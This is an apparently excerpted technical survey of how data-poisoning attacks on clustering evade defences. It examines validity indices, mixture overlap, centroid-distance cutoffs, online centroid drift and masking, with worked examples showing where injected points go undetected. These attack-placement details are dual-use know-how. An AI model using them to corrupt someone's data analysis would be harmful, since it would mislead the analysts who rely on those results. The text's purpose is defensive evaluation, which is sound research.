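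Now suppose an attacker injects three points at 100. If the analyst asks for three clusters, the algorithm can return the two genuine groups and the injected one, with a mean silhouette of 0.910. If she asks for two, it puts all six genuine points in one cluster, with a mean silhouette of 0.954. She picks two because the score is higher, and the genuine groups merge. The injected points cause this without overlapping either group. Each genuine point is on average 6 to 7.2 from the other five and 88 to 100 from the injected points, so the merged cluster looks compact by comparison.

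Neither test gives a warning here. The mean silhouette has risen from 0.866 to 0.954, and each injected point has a silhouette of 1. The attacker needs more than one point to achieve this. A single point at 100 makes the merged clustering score higher than the separate one (0.797 against 0.742), but a lone point has a silhouette of 0, so both values are below the clean score and a defender might notice the fall. Two points are enough to prevent this fall, raising the merged score to 0.948.

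Davies–Bouldin and Dunn also score better when the genuine groups merge. Calinski–Harabasz favours keeping them separate, with a score of 13,367 for three clusters and 803 for two. But if the analyst also tries five clusters, separating 2 from {0, 1} and 12 from {10, 11}, the index rises to 17,825. On the clean data it was highest for two clusters. The same injection can therefore merge or split the genuine groups depending on the index, so an attacker who knows which index the analyst uses has some control over the number of clusters.

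Three coincident points must lie beyond about 55 for the merged clustering to score higher. The genuine data end at 12, so a simple range check would find the injected points. The 2013 threat model requires the attacker's points to stay within fixed bounds, such as the smallest box that contains the data, which would rule out this injection. A range check is weaker when the data have hundreds of features, because small differences in many features can add up to a large distance. When the data have only one feature, rescaling it to run from 0 to 1 doesn't help either, because this shrinks all distances by the same factor and leaves the silhouette, a ratio of distances, unchanged.

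The published attacks provide little evidence about whether validity indices can detect injected points in real data. In the 2013 malware experiment, Biggio and colleagues used the Davies–Bouldin index only to choose the initial clusters, not the cut under attack, so it was never applied to data containing injected points. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether Davies–Bouldin resists poisoning.

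A high score on a validity index can be misleading even without an attacker. In *Are Cluster Validity Measures (In)valid?*, Gagolewski, Bartoszuk and Cena (2022) found that many of the clusterings that optimise common indices match expert knowledge quite poorly. An attacker may therefore lead the analyst to a bad clustering by pushing her towards the one that scores highest.

### What ordinary noise does to the scores

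Most of the evidence on how the indices behave on contaminated data comes from random or naturally occurring outliers. *Impact of Load Demand Dataset Characteristics on Clustering Validation Indices* (2021) examined household electricity use, where some households resemble no others. Removing these outliers improved the silhouette index, but the Davies–Bouldin index was better when they were included, each as its own cluster.

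The worked example shows why the two disagree. When a single point at 100 forms its own cluster, the mean silhouette falls from 0.866 to 0.742, because the lone point contributes a zero. Davies–Bouldin improves from 0.133 to 0.091, because a cluster of one has no spread and lies far from the others. The effect on Calinski–Harabasz depends on where the outlier lies. The electricity study reports that outliers near the centre of the data lower the index, and in the example a lone cluster at 6 lowers it from 150 to 75, while one at 100 raises it to 3,862. Scattered points can therefore push a score either way, so a defender needs to know which index she has to interpret a change.

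Dunn's index looks like a poor choice for an alarm, although the electricity study recommends it for data with many outliers. *Benchmarking of Clustering Validity Measures Revisited* (Simpson, Campello and Stojanovski, 2025) compared 26 indices on 16,177 new datasets and kept only one version of Dunn's, because its variants had performed badly in an earlier study and in the paper's own experiments. On one illustrative dataset, the paper compared the scores of many candidate clusterings with the Jaccard index, which measures agreement with the true clusters. Dunn's index and the silhouette were both highest for the true clustering, but over all the candidates the silhouette had a correlation of 0.77 with the Jaccard index and Dunn's had 0.04.

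That difference matters more in an attack than in ordinary use. Injected points may keep the true clustering out of the candidates, and the analyst then has to pick from what remains. In the same illustration, without the true clustering, she would have chosen one with a Jaccard value close to 0.9 using the silhouette, and one below 0.6 using Dunn's index. An alarm also needs a score that worsens steadily as the clustering gets worse, and an index can be highest at the true clustering without doing that.

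Simpson and colleagues also considered what to do with points that an algorithm labels as noise. They state that none of their 26 indices can treat background noise as a cluster without seriously impairing its assessment of the clustering. Such a "cluster" is neither compact and well separated, as the traditional indices assume, nor dense, as the density-based ones assume. Making every noise point a cluster of its own distorts the measures of separation. They therefore leave the noise out, compute the index on the remaining points and multiply by the share that remains:

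adjusted index = index × (N − N_noise) / N.

If an algorithm labelled the three points at 100 as noise, the silhouette in the example would be 0.866 × 6/9, or 0.577, an obvious drop. But this drop only reflects the number of noise points, which the defender could count directly. The same multiplication would improve the score on an index such as Davies–Bouldin, which is positive and better when lower, so the defender would have to invert the index first. An attacker can also avoid the noise label. DBSCAN with a MinPts of 3 (counting the point itself) would accept three coincident points as a dense cluster.

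Other analysts drop the noise points and apply no correction. *Towards Automated Recommendation of Steady-State Detection Algorithms for Software Performance Benchmarks* (2026) computes the silhouette and Davies–Bouldin indices on the non-outlier points only. An injected point that the algorithm labels as noise then affects the score only if it changes the clusters.

The stress tests by Semoglou and colleagues come closer to an injection experiment. Their method, K-SIL, is a version of k-means in which points with higher silhouettes have more influence on the centroids. They added synthetic outliers to two datasets, one of protein measurements in mice and one of Reuters news articles, at levels from 1% to 20%. In one set of runs they kept all the original points, and in the other the outliers replaced some of them. They measured the damage with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 when the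 clusters match the known classes perfectly and about 0 when they match no better than chance.

When the outliers were extra points, the silhouette declined, but the grouping of the original points stayed fairly stable. When the outliers replaced original points, agreement with the known classes usually fell more than the silhouette did, and on the news articles the silhouette rose. An alarm based on the silhouette could therefore go off when the clustering had suffered little and miss more serious damage. Some of the damage in the replacement runs was unavoidable, since replacing points destroys information. The outliers were also synthetic, so the tests don't show what an attacker who was trying to keep the silhouette high could do.

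The same paper shows why a defender can't use one silhouette threshold for all datasets. Ordinary k-means had a silhouette of only 0.184 on BBC news articles, although its clusters closely matched the topics (adjusted Rand index 0.830). On radar measurements of the ionosphere, its silhouette was 0.563, but its clusters barely matched the known classes (adjusted Rand index 0.051). A test that looks for a drop in the silhouette therefore needs an earlier score from the same kind of data.

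Baragilly and Gabr try to make the index itself robust. They replace each cluster's mean with either its spatial median (the position with the smallest total distance to the cluster's points) or a medoid (a central member of the cluster). Their index divides the average distance between these centres by the average distance from points to their own centre, so higher values are better. They also reduce the number of dimensions and trim the data by leaving out the worst-fitting points while estimating the clusters.

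The paper tests the new index on artificial data with 500 dimensions, five clusters and 10% random outliers. In one diagnostic run, the true clustering scored 4,039, plain k-means 909 and trimmed k-means 369. The paper takes this as evidence that the index ranks clusterings correctly, but it doesn't compare either k-means result with the true labels, so readers can't tell whether trimmed k-means really gave the worst clustering. Its low score is surprising, because trimming is meant to protect against outliers like these. The paper also doesn't run the silhouette, Davies–Bouldin or Calinski–Harabasz index on the same data, so the experiment can't show that the new index is more robust than the old ones.

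Using a median would not solve the problem of inauthentic clusters. In the worked example, without trimming, the median-based index is 10 for the clean data. Injecting three points at 1 raises it to 17.5, and injecting three at 100, as a separate cluster, raises it to 99. A median is robust to a minority of bad points within a cluster, but in an inauthentic cluster the bad points are the majority, so they determine the median.

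### Direct tests of an index as an alarm

Few studies have directly tested whether a validity index can detect injected points in clustering. Even attacks on clustering were still little explored in 2024, according to *Sonic*. In a related use, *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) clusters the internal activations of a neural network and treats a high silhouette score as suspicious, because the activations separate cleanly into two groups when the data are poisoned.

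Manukyan and Ceyhan use the silhouette to separate true clusters from clusters of noise, which is close to what a defender against injected data wants. Their algorithm finds candidate clusters and keeps the set with the highest average silhouette. They point out that a group of noise points can look like a separate cluster or make two clusters look like one. Selecting for a high silhouette should work best when the noise is thinly spread. A tight cluster of injected points has a high silhouette, so this rule would tend to keep it.

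A direct test would not be hard to run. Researchers could record the index for clean batches, inject points with a known attack and check how often the score leaves its normal range, in either direction, while keeping false alarms at an acceptable rate. In the 2013 malware experiment, Biggio and colleagues could have recorded the Davies–Bouldin index as they injected points, but they reported only the damage and the number of clusters.

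## Misclassification overlap between clusters

Misclassification overlap measures how often a fitted Gaussian mixture would put a point from one cluster into another. It compares the clusters' bell-shaped distributions, whereas validity indices mostly compare distances. In *Simulating Data to Study Performance of Finite Mixture Modeling and Clustering Algorithms*, Maitra and Melnykov (2010) calculated overlap exactly for every pair of clusters so that they could generate artificial datasets of known difficulty for testing clustering algorithms. Nobody appears to have published a test of overlap as a check for injected points, so its value against an attacker can only be inferred from the formulas and worked examples.

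### The overlap of two clusters

Let clusters i and j have shares πᵢ and πⱼ of the points and fitted densities φᵢ and φⱼ. Of the two, the mixture prefers cluster j for a point x if πⱼφⱼ(x) > πᵢφᵢ(x). Write ω(j|i) for the probability that this happens to a point drawn from cluster i. The overlap adds the errors in both directions:

ωᵢⱼ = ω(j|i) + ω(i|j).

It is close to 0 for well-separated clusters and reaches 1 when nothing distinguishes them.

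The calculation is short if the clusters have equal shares and the same covariance matrix Σ. Rescale the data so that each cluster has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The distance between the centres μᵢ and μⱼ is then the Mahalanobis distance,

d = √((μⱼ − μᵢ)′ Σ⁻¹ (μⱼ − μᵢ)).

Every point goes to the nearer centre, so the boundary lies halfway between them. A point from cluster i crosses it only by landing more than d/2 standard deviations from its centre in the direction of j. The probability of that is Φ(−d/2), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Cluster j has the same error rate, which gives

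ωᵢⱼ = 2Φ(−d/2).

With unequal shares, the boundary moves towards the smaller cluster, and ω(j|i) becomes Φ(−d/2 + log(πⱼ/πᵢ)/d). With different covariance matrices, the boundary is curved and ω(j|i) usually has no short formula. The *MixSim* package (Melnykov, Chen and Maitra, 2012) computes these probabilities numerically.

A defender who uses k-means can also compute an overlap by treating the clusters as round and equally wide. *Kernel-estimated Nonparametric Overlap-Based Syncytial Clustering* (2018) estimates their common variance as W/((N − K)p), where p is the number of features and W, N and K are as in the Calinski–Harabasz index. (The paper prints the overlap formula without its minus sign, which would give values above 1.) In the earlier validity-index example, the six clean points (0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 12) have a W of 4 and a common variance of 1. Their centroids are 10 apart, so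 the overlap is 2Φ(−5), or about 6 in 10 million. Adding a bridge point at 5 raises the overlap to 0.012. Adding three points at 1 instead lowers it to about 4 in 100 billion, so overlap, like the silhouette, improves when an attacker hides points deep inside a cluster.

### The matrix of pairwise overlaps

With more than two clusters, Melnykov and colleagues put the misclassification probabilities in a matrix, with a row for the cluster a point comes from and a column for the cluster it is assigned to. They summarise the matrix by the mean and maximum of the pairwise overlaps. Their example is the Iris data, which has four measurements on 50 flowers from each of three species. Versicolor and Virginica have misclassification probabilities of 0.023 and 0.026, which add up to an overlap of 0.049. Setosa hardly overlaps with either, so the maximum overlap is 0.049 and the mean over the three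 pairs is 0.016.

*Latent characterisation of the complete BATSE gamma ray bursts catalogue* (2026) uses a third summary, the generalised overlap. It equals (λ − 1)/(K − 1), where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of pairwise overlaps with ones on the diagonal. For the Iris data, it is about 0.025.

An alarm would work better with the maximum overlap than with the mean, because an attack on one pair of clusters may barely change the mean. The 2014 malware experiment had 40 clusters before the attack, which make 780 pairs. If the overlap of one pair rose from 0 to 0.05, the mean would rise by less than 0.0001.

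*Multivariate t-Mixtures-Model-based Cluster Analysis of BATSE Catalog* (2017) plots simulated pairs of clusters with overlaps of 0.001, 0.05 and 0.1. At 0.001, the contours of the two clusters are completely separate. Melnykov and colleagues likewise use a mean overlap of 0.001 to illustrate well-separated clusters and 0.05 to illustrate substantial overlap.

### Merging components that overlap

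A mixture may need several Gaussian components to describe one cluster that isn't bell-shaped. Hennig (2010), in *Methods for merging Gaussian mixture components*, proposes several ways to decide which components belong together, including one based on estimated misclassification probabilities. He notes that the problem is not statistically identifiable, so the analyst must decide what counts as a cluster.

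Hennig's program *mergenormals* computes the chosen criterion for every pair of components and merges the pair with the highest value. It then recomputes the criterion for the merged cluster and carries on until no pair reaches a cut-off. Kyoya and Yamanishi (2021), in *Summarizing Finite Mixture Model with Overlapping Quantification*, give the formula for the misclassification version. Let γᵢ(x) be the probability, according to the mixture, that point x came from component i. The estimated probability of misclassifying a point of i as j is

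M(j|i) = (sum of γᵢ(x) over the points assigned to j) / (sum of γᵢ(x) over all points),

and the criterion is the larger of M(j|i) and M(i|j). Unlike the overlap of Maitra and Melnykov, this uses the actual data points as well as the fitted distributions.

Kyoya and Yamanishi point out that two identical components, i and j, can fall short of the top overlap score, because any of their points assigned to a third component count towards neither M(j|i) nor M(i|j). They correct this by choosing only between i and j when assigning each point.

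Merging gives an attacker another way to join clusters, although recomputing the criterion after each merger makes this harder. Suppose two clusters with standard deviation 1 lie 10 apart, and the injected points, 10% of the total, form a component with standard deviation 1.5 halfway between them. The mixture would misclassify about 5% of that component into each cluster. With a cut-off of 0.03, the program merges the injected component with one cluster. Most points in the merged cluster are far from the other cluster, so the criterion drops to about 0.009 and the merging stops, whereas single linkage would have joined all three components. But if the injected component has standard deviation 3 and makes up 30% of the data, the criterion after the first merger is still about 0.07, so the program merges the two genuine clusters as well.

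### Injecting points into two clusters

*Tractable Measure of Component Overlap for Gaussian Mixture Models* (2014) notes that overlap increases when clusters are more spread out or their centres are closer together. An injection changes the overlap if it changes either the spread or the distance between centres in the fitted mixture.

Suppose two clusters have 1,000 points each, with standard deviation 1 and centres 10 apart. If 10% of the points in each cluster are injected, half of them 4 units to the left of the centre and half 4 units to the right, the centre doesn't move. The variance becomes 2.5, with 0.9 × 1 from the genuine points and 0.1 × 16 from the injected ones, so the standard deviation is 1.58. The Mahalanobis distance falls from 10 to 10/1.58, or 6.32, and the overlap rises to 2Φ(−3.16), about 0.0016.

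| Position of the injected 10% | Fitted standard deviation | Distance between fitted centres | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No injection | 1 | 10 | 0.0000006 |
| 4 units either side of each centre | 1.58 | 10 | 0.0016 |
| Halfway between the clusters | 1.77 | 9 | 0.011 |
| 1 unit either side of each centre | 1 | 10 | 0.0000006 |
| At the centres | 0.95 | 10 | 0.00000014 |

Injecting points at 4 units makes the overlap about 2,700 times larger. Points injected halfway between the clusters increase it even more, because they widen both clusters and pull the centres together. Points injected at the centres make the clusters look tighter and cut the overlap to about a quarter of its original size. Points exactly one standard deviation from a cluster's centre leave the variance unchanged, so an attacker can inject any number of them without changing the overlap.

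These figures assume that the analyst fits exactly two clusters. If she instead chooses the number using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards fit and penalises extra parameters, the best-scoring model will give each group of injected points its own component. The two main clusters then return to roughly their clean widths, and their overlap returns to about 6 in 10 million. The attack would then be visible in the number of clusters instead of the overlap.

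### A fixed threshold and a comparison over time

A fixed threshold would miss every injection in the table unless the defender set it very low. Even the halfway points produce an overlap of 0.011, less than a quarter of the overlap in the untampered Iris data. Injection at 4 units would reach 0.05 only if about 37% of each cluster were injected points, assuming they all stay in the cluster they were aimed at. A threshold of 0.001 would catch the 10% injection, but it would also flag any dataset whose genuine clusters touch.

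Comparing the overlap with its value in an earlier, clean batch works much better on this example, because a 2,700-fold rise is easy to notice. Smaller rises are harder to interpret, because the overlap of well-separated clusters is extremely sensitive to their spread. With 1,000 points in each cluster, sampling error in the standard deviation is typically about 1.6%, which alone changes the overlap by a factor of 1.5. If the genuine clusters become 10% wider for a reason unrelated to injection, the overlap rises nearly tenfold. Bridge points making up 0.2% of the data, about the share that broke up the digit clusters, only double it.

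The huge ratio also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. In the equal-covariance case, overlap is a transformation of d, so a defender loses no information by comparing d directly, and a fall in d from 10 to 6.3 is easier to judge. The overlap of 6 in 10 million for clean data depends on the shape of the bell curve five standard deviations from the centre, where a cluster of 1,000 points will almost never have any data to confirm it.

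The closest published work to such a comparison, *Mixture Complexity and Its Application to Gradual Clustering Change Detection* (Kyoya and Yamanishi, 2020), tracks a different number. It defines mixture complexity as the amount of information that a point's position gives about which component it came from. The exponential of mixture complexity works as a continuous count of clusters. This count is 2.00 for two separate clusters of equal size. In the paper's illustrations, it is 1.39 for two heavily overlapping clusters and 1.21 for two separate clusters of very unequal size. Because mixture complexity can change before the estimated number of components does, Kyoya and Yamanishi use it to detect gradual changes in data arriving over time. They consider natural changes, not changes caused by an attacker.

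Mixture complexity would detect the injection poorly at 4 units, where the effective count falls only from 2.00 to about 1.99. It does better when inauthentic data form a new, separate cluster, which raises the count to about 2.58 if it holds 10% of the data.

That rise depends on the fitted mixture having a third component. Urano, Yuki and Yamanishi (2024), in *Clustering Change Sign Detection by Fusing Mixture Complexity*, warn that if the estimated number of components is too low, the method can treat an emerging cluster as part of an old one and detect it late. Their version averages the measure over several possible numbers of components, weighted by their probability. An attacker who adds points slowly would exploit the same delay, but the paper does not test that either.

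### Injections that leave the overlap low

The defender calculates overlap from a mixture fitted to the contaminated data, so the attacker has already influenced every quantity in the formula. Hennig (2023), in *Some issues in robust clustering*, notes that a single outlier can make the estimated mean and covariance of a Gaussian component arbitrarily wrong. This distortion can hide injected points from distance checks, an effect called masking. It can also help an overlap check detect them, since a wider cluster raises the overlap, but only if the cluster widens toward another cluster.

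In two dimensions, an attacker can improve the overlap score by injecting points well outside each cluster's normal range. Suppose the injected points make up 10% of each cluster and lie 4 units from its centre, at right angles to the line joining the centres. They make the clusters much wider, but not towards each other. Along the joining line, they are level with the centres, so the overlap falls to 0.00000014, the same value as when they are placed at the centres.

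The attacker can also cancel a rise in variance by injecting points at the cluster centres. In one dimension, a point injected 4 units from the centre adds as much variance as 15 points injected at the centre remove. To hide 1% of fringe points, she would need to inject another 15% at the centres, which is a lot of extra data. Limiting how much data each contributor can submit would make this harder.

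Injected data that forms its own separate cluster can escape detection without overlapping the real clusters. Adding a third cluster far from the other two leaves the maximum overlap at 6 in 10 million and reduces the mean to a third of that. Miller and colleagues argue that, unless such a cluster is highly unusual, there may be no objective basis for suspecting it. Even if it is unusual, an analyst could reasonably take its distinctiveness as a sign that it is real. Hennig makes a similar point about ordinary outliers, saying he knows of no formal definition that distinguishes a group of them from a legitimate cluster.

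If the number of clusters is fixed, overlap fails in the same way as the silhouette. Hennig describes how a distant outlier, or a tight group of outliers, can force the original clusters of a Gaussian mixture to merge. Suppose 10% of the data in the running example form an injected cluster at 100 and the analyst asks for two clusters. The genuine clusters merge, and the overlap between the merged cluster and the injected one is practically zero, which is better than the value for the clean data.

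One-point clusters, like those that random injections produced in the malware experiments of Biggio and colleagues, have no spread from which to estimate a covariance matrix. The analyst has to impose a minimum spread, and the overlap then depends partly on the value chosen.

Overlap can also be high without any attack if the genuine clusters aren't Gaussian. Hennig notes that, given enough data, a consistent method for choosing the number of components will fit several Gaussian components to a non-Gaussian cluster. These may overlap heavily because they are parts of the same group. Merging them first helps, but the merging cut-off then determines how much overlap can remain to trigger an alarm. The 2018 kernel-based paper estimates overlap nonparametrically, without assuming a shape for the clusters. That should reduce errors from assuming the wrong shape, but the estimate would still come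 from contaminated data.

Another possibility is to fit a mixture that allows for some bad points. *Parsimonious mixtures of multivariate contaminated normal distributions* (2013) describes one that identifies them within each cluster and gives them less weight in the mean and covariance. If it worked on the injection at 4 units, the overlap would stay near its clean value and would not trigger the alarm. A defender could instead fit both an ordinary and a robust mixture and look for a large gap between their overlaps, which would not require an earlier batch. This is untested, and genuine clusters with heavy tails would also produce a gap. *MixSim* would be convenient for testing it, since the package generates clusters with a chosen overlap and can add outliers, 10 to a dataset of 500 in one example. It sets the overlap before adding them, so a researcher would have to refit the mixture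 afterwards to measure how much the overlap changed.

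## Distance from the centroid

Misclassification overlap is measured between pairs of clusters, so a defender who uses it to correctly detect injected data still can't tell which points to remove. Centroid distance is measured for each point, and the simplest test flags all points beyond a cutoff.

### Euclidean and Mahalanobis cutoffs

Let c be a cluster's centroid and r the cutoff. The Euclidean test flags a point x if its straight-line distance from the centroid is too large:

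‖x − c‖ > r.

Euclidean distance from the centroid treats all directions alike, which suits round clusters. The Mahalanobis test instead flags a point x if its Mahalanobis distance from the centroid, calculated with the cluster's own covariance matrix, is greater than a threshold r.

In a cluster with a standard deviation of 5 horizontally and 1 vertically, a point 8 units to the right of the centroid is farther away than a point 4 units above it, so a Euclidean test flags the point on the right first. A Mahalanobis test flags the point above first, because that point is 4 standard deviations from the centroid and the point on the right is only 1.6.

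The defender can set the cutoff from clean data or remove a fixed share of the points, such as the farthest 5%. Removing a fixed share deletes genuine points even when there is no attack.

Some injected points pass at any distance cutoff. Points placed at a cluster's centroid have a distance of zero. An inauthentic cluster also passes if the algorithm gives it its own centroid, because its points are then close to that centroid.

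### How far the points that pass can move the centre

A cutoff is still useful against points that pass it, because it limits the damage they do to the centroid. Suppose a cluster has n genuine points with mean c, and the attacker adds m points within r of c. If no genuine point changes cluster, the new mean differs from c by the sum of the injected points' displacements divided by n + m. No displacement is longer than r, so

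shift ≤ mr/(n + m).

With 100 injected points among 900 genuine ones and a distance cutoff of 3, the centroid moves by at most 0.3. The attacker reaches this limit by placing all 100 points at the same spot on the cutoff boundary.

In the formula, r is measured from the genuine centre, which the defender doesn't know. If she measures from the mean of the contaminated data instead, the injected points also move the allowed region. The largest shift s then satisfies s = m(s + r)/(n + m), which gives s = mr/n, or 0.33 in the example.

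The condition that no genuine point changes cluster matters more. K-means draws the boundary halfway between two centroids, so moving one centroid 0.3 towards the other moves the boundary by 0.15. Any genuine points in the strip it crosses change cluster, both centroids move again, and the bound no longer applies. The bound also doesn't apply to single linkage or DBSCAN, which don't use centroids.

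The bound is weak when there are many features. If a cluster has p independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, a typical genuine point lies about √p from the centre. For images with 784 pixels that is 28, so a cutoff below 28 would remove about half of the genuine data or more. An attacker can therefore place every injected point 28 from the centre in a single direction, along which genuine points typically vary by 1. The same 100 injected points among 900 genuine ones can then move the centroid by 2.8 standard deviations in that direction. Mahalanobis distance doesn't help, since it also grows with √p.

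### Drift when the centre follows the data

Many systems update their centroids as data arrive. An attacker can then put a point at the edge of the accepted region, wait for the centroid to move, and put the next point at the new edge. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) analyses how far an attacker can move the centroid this way. The detector in the paper has one centroid, accepts any point within distance r of it, and updates it after every accepted point. The attacker knows the algorithm and the data, can add points but not change existing ones, and wants the detector to accept a particular malicious point that is initially outside the region.

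The attacker's best strategy is to place each point on the line from the current centre to the malicious point, at exactly the detector's radius r from the centre. If the detector keeps all its data, i injected points move a centre based on n initial points by at most ln(1 + i/n) radii, because each new point counts for less as the data accumulate. Nelson and Joseph analysed this case in 2006. If the detector keeps only n points at a time, each injected point has the same influence, and the shift is i/n radii.

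| Shift of the centre, in radii | Injected points needed, all data kept (n = 1,000) | Injected points needed, window of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 650 | 500 |
| 1 | about 1,700 | 1,000 |
| 3 | about 19,000 | 3,000 |
| 5 | about 147,000 | 5,000 |

For small attacks, it hardly matters whether the points arrive one at a time or in a single batch. Adding 100 points one at a time to 900, with r = 3, moves the centre by at most 0.32 if the detector keeps every point. Over the long run, repeated updates can move the centre without limit, whereas a single batch can never move it by more than r.

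The i/n result holds exactly for a detector that removes the current mean, weighted as one point, at each step, and on average for one that removes a random point. Kloft and Laskov also tried removing the nearest neighbour of each new point, which should preserve more of the original data. In simulations, the centre still moved in proportion to the number of injected points, and it moved faster in higher dimensions.

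These figures assume that the attacker supplies all the new data. If she supplies only a fraction ν, the genuine points pull the centre back. When the centre is D radii from where it began, each step adds an average push of ν/n and an average pull of (1 − ν)D/n. The two cancel at

D = ν/(1 − ν).

An attacker who controls 10% of the traffic can expect to move the centre by no more than 0.11 radii, however long the attack continues. For a radius of r = 3, this limit is 0.33, the same as for a single batch measured from its own mean.

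This ceiling requires genuine points that keep averaging to the original centre, and a detector that accepts all of them. Kloft and Laskov call the second assumption artificial, because a region that has moved will exclude some genuine points on the far side, and those points stop pulling. They therefore add a guard that resets the detector and stops its updates if it would reject more than a fraction α of the genuine points. The ceiling becomes

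(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α)),

which is 0.058 radii for ν = 5% and α = 0.5%, compared with 0.053 without the correction. To use the guard, the defender needs a reliable estimate of how many genuine points the detector is rejecting.

They tested the theory on 2,950 real web requests and 20 kinds of exploit. With full control of the new data and a window of 250 requests, the attacker never had to overwrite more than 35% of the window. With partial control, she needed between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic according to the formula, depending on the exploit. In a simulation of one exploit with a predicted threshold of 15.2%, the attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%. All the exploits were at most 0.18 radii outside the accepted region, and a more distant target would need a larger share.

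This analysis does not cover clustering with several centroids, where a genuine point that no longer fits one cluster can join another. This weakens the pull just as rejection does, so the ceiling of ν/(1 − ν) is unproven for k-means with regular updates. The analysis also assumes a stable genuine centre, although analysts use a moving window because they expect the data to change.

A defender can prevent drift by never updating the centre. The filters in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) compute their centroids from an initial dataset, so even an attacker who knows the rule can't move them. But with a fixed centre, genuine changes in the data eventually look like an attack.

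### Masking

When a defender estimates the centre and spread from contaminated data, injected points can shift the centre towards themselves and increase the spread enough to escape detection. For example, 80 genuine points with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, combined with 20 injected points at 10, have a mean of 2. Their variance is 0.8 × (1 + 4) + 0.2 × 64, or 16.8, so the standard deviation is 4.1. The injected points lie (10 − 2)/4.1, or 1.95, standard deviations from the mean, so a cutoff of 3 doesn't flag any of them.

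If injected points make up a fraction ε of a cluster and all sit at one position, they are never more than √((1 − ε)/ε) standard deviations from the centroid, however far they are from the other points. The limit is 2 for 20% and 3 for 10%, so a cutoff of 3 can't flag a tight group that makes up 10% or more of a cluster, wherever the group lies. The same limit holds for Mahalanobis distance in any number of dimensions.

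A Euclidean cutoff of 3, fixed in advance, does better here because the injected points are 8 from the mean. But the mean has moved, so the cutoff also flags every genuine point below −1, about 13 of the 80.

The median and the median absolute deviation (MAD) are less affected by this distortion. The MAD is the median distance of the points from their median, and multiplying it by 1.48 makes it match the standard deviation for bell-shaped data. In the example, the median is about 0.32 and the scaled MAD about 1.38, so the injected points lie about 7 scaled MADs from the median and are easy to flag. Robust estimates limit the attacker's influence but don't remove it, since the median still moved from 0 to 0.32.

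Data with many features need a robust covariance matrix, and a common choice is the minimum covariance determinant. The algorithm searches for the subset of at least half the points whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, which is roughly the most compact subset. It takes the centre and covariance of that subset, rescales the covariance, and uses both to compute every point's Mahalanobis distance from the centre. Distant injected points are left out of the estimates as long as there are enough other points to fill the subset.

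This only works if genuine points are the majority in each cluster, not just overall. An attacker who controls 5% of a dataset of 10,000 points has 500, enough to outnumber the genuine members of a cluster of 250. The subset also needs more points than there are features, since otherwise the determinant is zero whichever points are chosen. The digit data of Biggio and colleagues don't meet this condition because they have more pixels per image than images per digit.

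A third difficulty is that the defender has to cluster the data before estimating anything within a cluster. If injected points have caused k-means to merge a group of 60 genuine points with a group of 40, the most compact half may come entirely from the larger group, and the test then flags the 40 points in the smaller group. Trimming during the clustering is meant to avoid this problem.

### One altered point that stays inside the limits

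Robust estimates make distant points harder to hide, but an adaptive attacker doesn't need them. The spill-over attack by Chhabra and colleagues alters a single point and works on two clusters at a time. The attacker picks the point in the first cluster that is closest to the centroid of the second. She then searches for the alteration that changes the clustering most, as measured by the pairwise distance of Biggio and colleagues, while keeping the change in each feature within a set limit. She needs the clustering that results from each candidate alteration, but she doesn't need to know the algorithm.

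To set the limits, the paper uses Mahalanobis depth, which for a point at Mahalanobis distance d is

depth = 1/(1 + d²).

Depth is 1 at the centre, 0.5 at one standard deviation and 0.1 at three. Depth computed from the whole dataset would be misleading when there are two clusters. If they are equal in size and centred at 0 and 10, the empty position at 5 is the mean of all the data and so has the maximum depth. Chhabra and colleagues therefore compute the depth separately for each cluster and add the results. If each cluster has a standard deviation of 1, the total is 0.08 at position 5 and 1.01 at the centre of either cluster.

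With many features, the covariance matrix may have no inverse, in which case the depth can't be computed. The paper's alternative is to compute the summed depth of the point's value on each feature separately and take the lowest result. The attacker chooses her limits so that the altered point stays above the 0.1 quantile of this coordinate-wise depth, meaning that at least 10% of the data look more unusual than her point.

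| Data | Algorithm | Points | Points that changed cluster | Depth quantile of the altered point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small digit images, 4 to 1 | Ward's linkage | 363 | 24 | 0.10 |
| Small digit images, 9 to 8 | Ward's linkage | 354 | 21 | 0.285 |
| MNIST digit images, 4 to 1 | Ward's linkage | 400 | 11 | 0.49 |
| MNIST digit images, 3 to 2 | Ward's linkage | 400 | 2 | 0.828 |
| Wheat kernels | K-means | 140 | 2 | 0.28 |
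| Hand postures | K-means | 400 | 5 | 0.27 |

The k-means counts include the altered point, so only one other wheat kernel and four other hand postures switched clusters. The counts for Ward's linkage appear to include it too. The larger counts all come from Ward's linkage, probably because altering one image can change which groups merge, moving a whole group at once. The paper doesn't report how many points switch after a random alteration of the same size, so some of the switching may be ordinary instability.

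A defender who removed the 5% of points with the lowest coordinate-wise depth would keep all six altered points. Removing 10% might catch the one in the first row, but would also discard about 36 genuine images.

Chhabra and colleagues go further than their evidence when they conclude that the altered points can't be detected as outliers. Coordinate-wise depth ignores relations between features. If two features have a correlation of 0.95, the point (2, −2) is only two standard deviations from the mean on each, but its Mahalanobis distance is 12.6. In the wheat data, compactness is calculated from area and perimeter. The attack limits each feature separately and doesn't preserve this formula, so a defender could check whether each kernel's compactness matches its area and perimeter.

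The paper also has a theorem for k-means. In its proof, the attacker takes a point x from the first cluster and moves it exactly onto the second centroid c₂, where no distance test would flag it. This leaves c₂ unchanged, but the first centroid c₁ moves away from x's old position by ‖x − c₁‖/(n₁ − 1), where n₁ is the original size of the first cluster. A genuine point that was only slightly closer to c₁ than to c₂ may now be closer to c₂, in which case the old clusters are no longer a stable result for k-means.

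The theorem states only that such a point "may exist", and its proof depends on one lying close enough to the boundary. Suppose the first cluster has 100 points, the centroids are 10 apart, and x starts on the line between them, 4 from its own centroid. Removing x moves that centroid by 0.04 and the boundary by 0.02. If no genuine point lies in the strip the boundary crosses, none spills over. The theorem also doesn't give the number of points that will switch clusters, and it doesn't cover Ward's linkage, which gave the largest effects. Its attacker can move a point all the way into another cluster, which the limits in the experiments may not allow.

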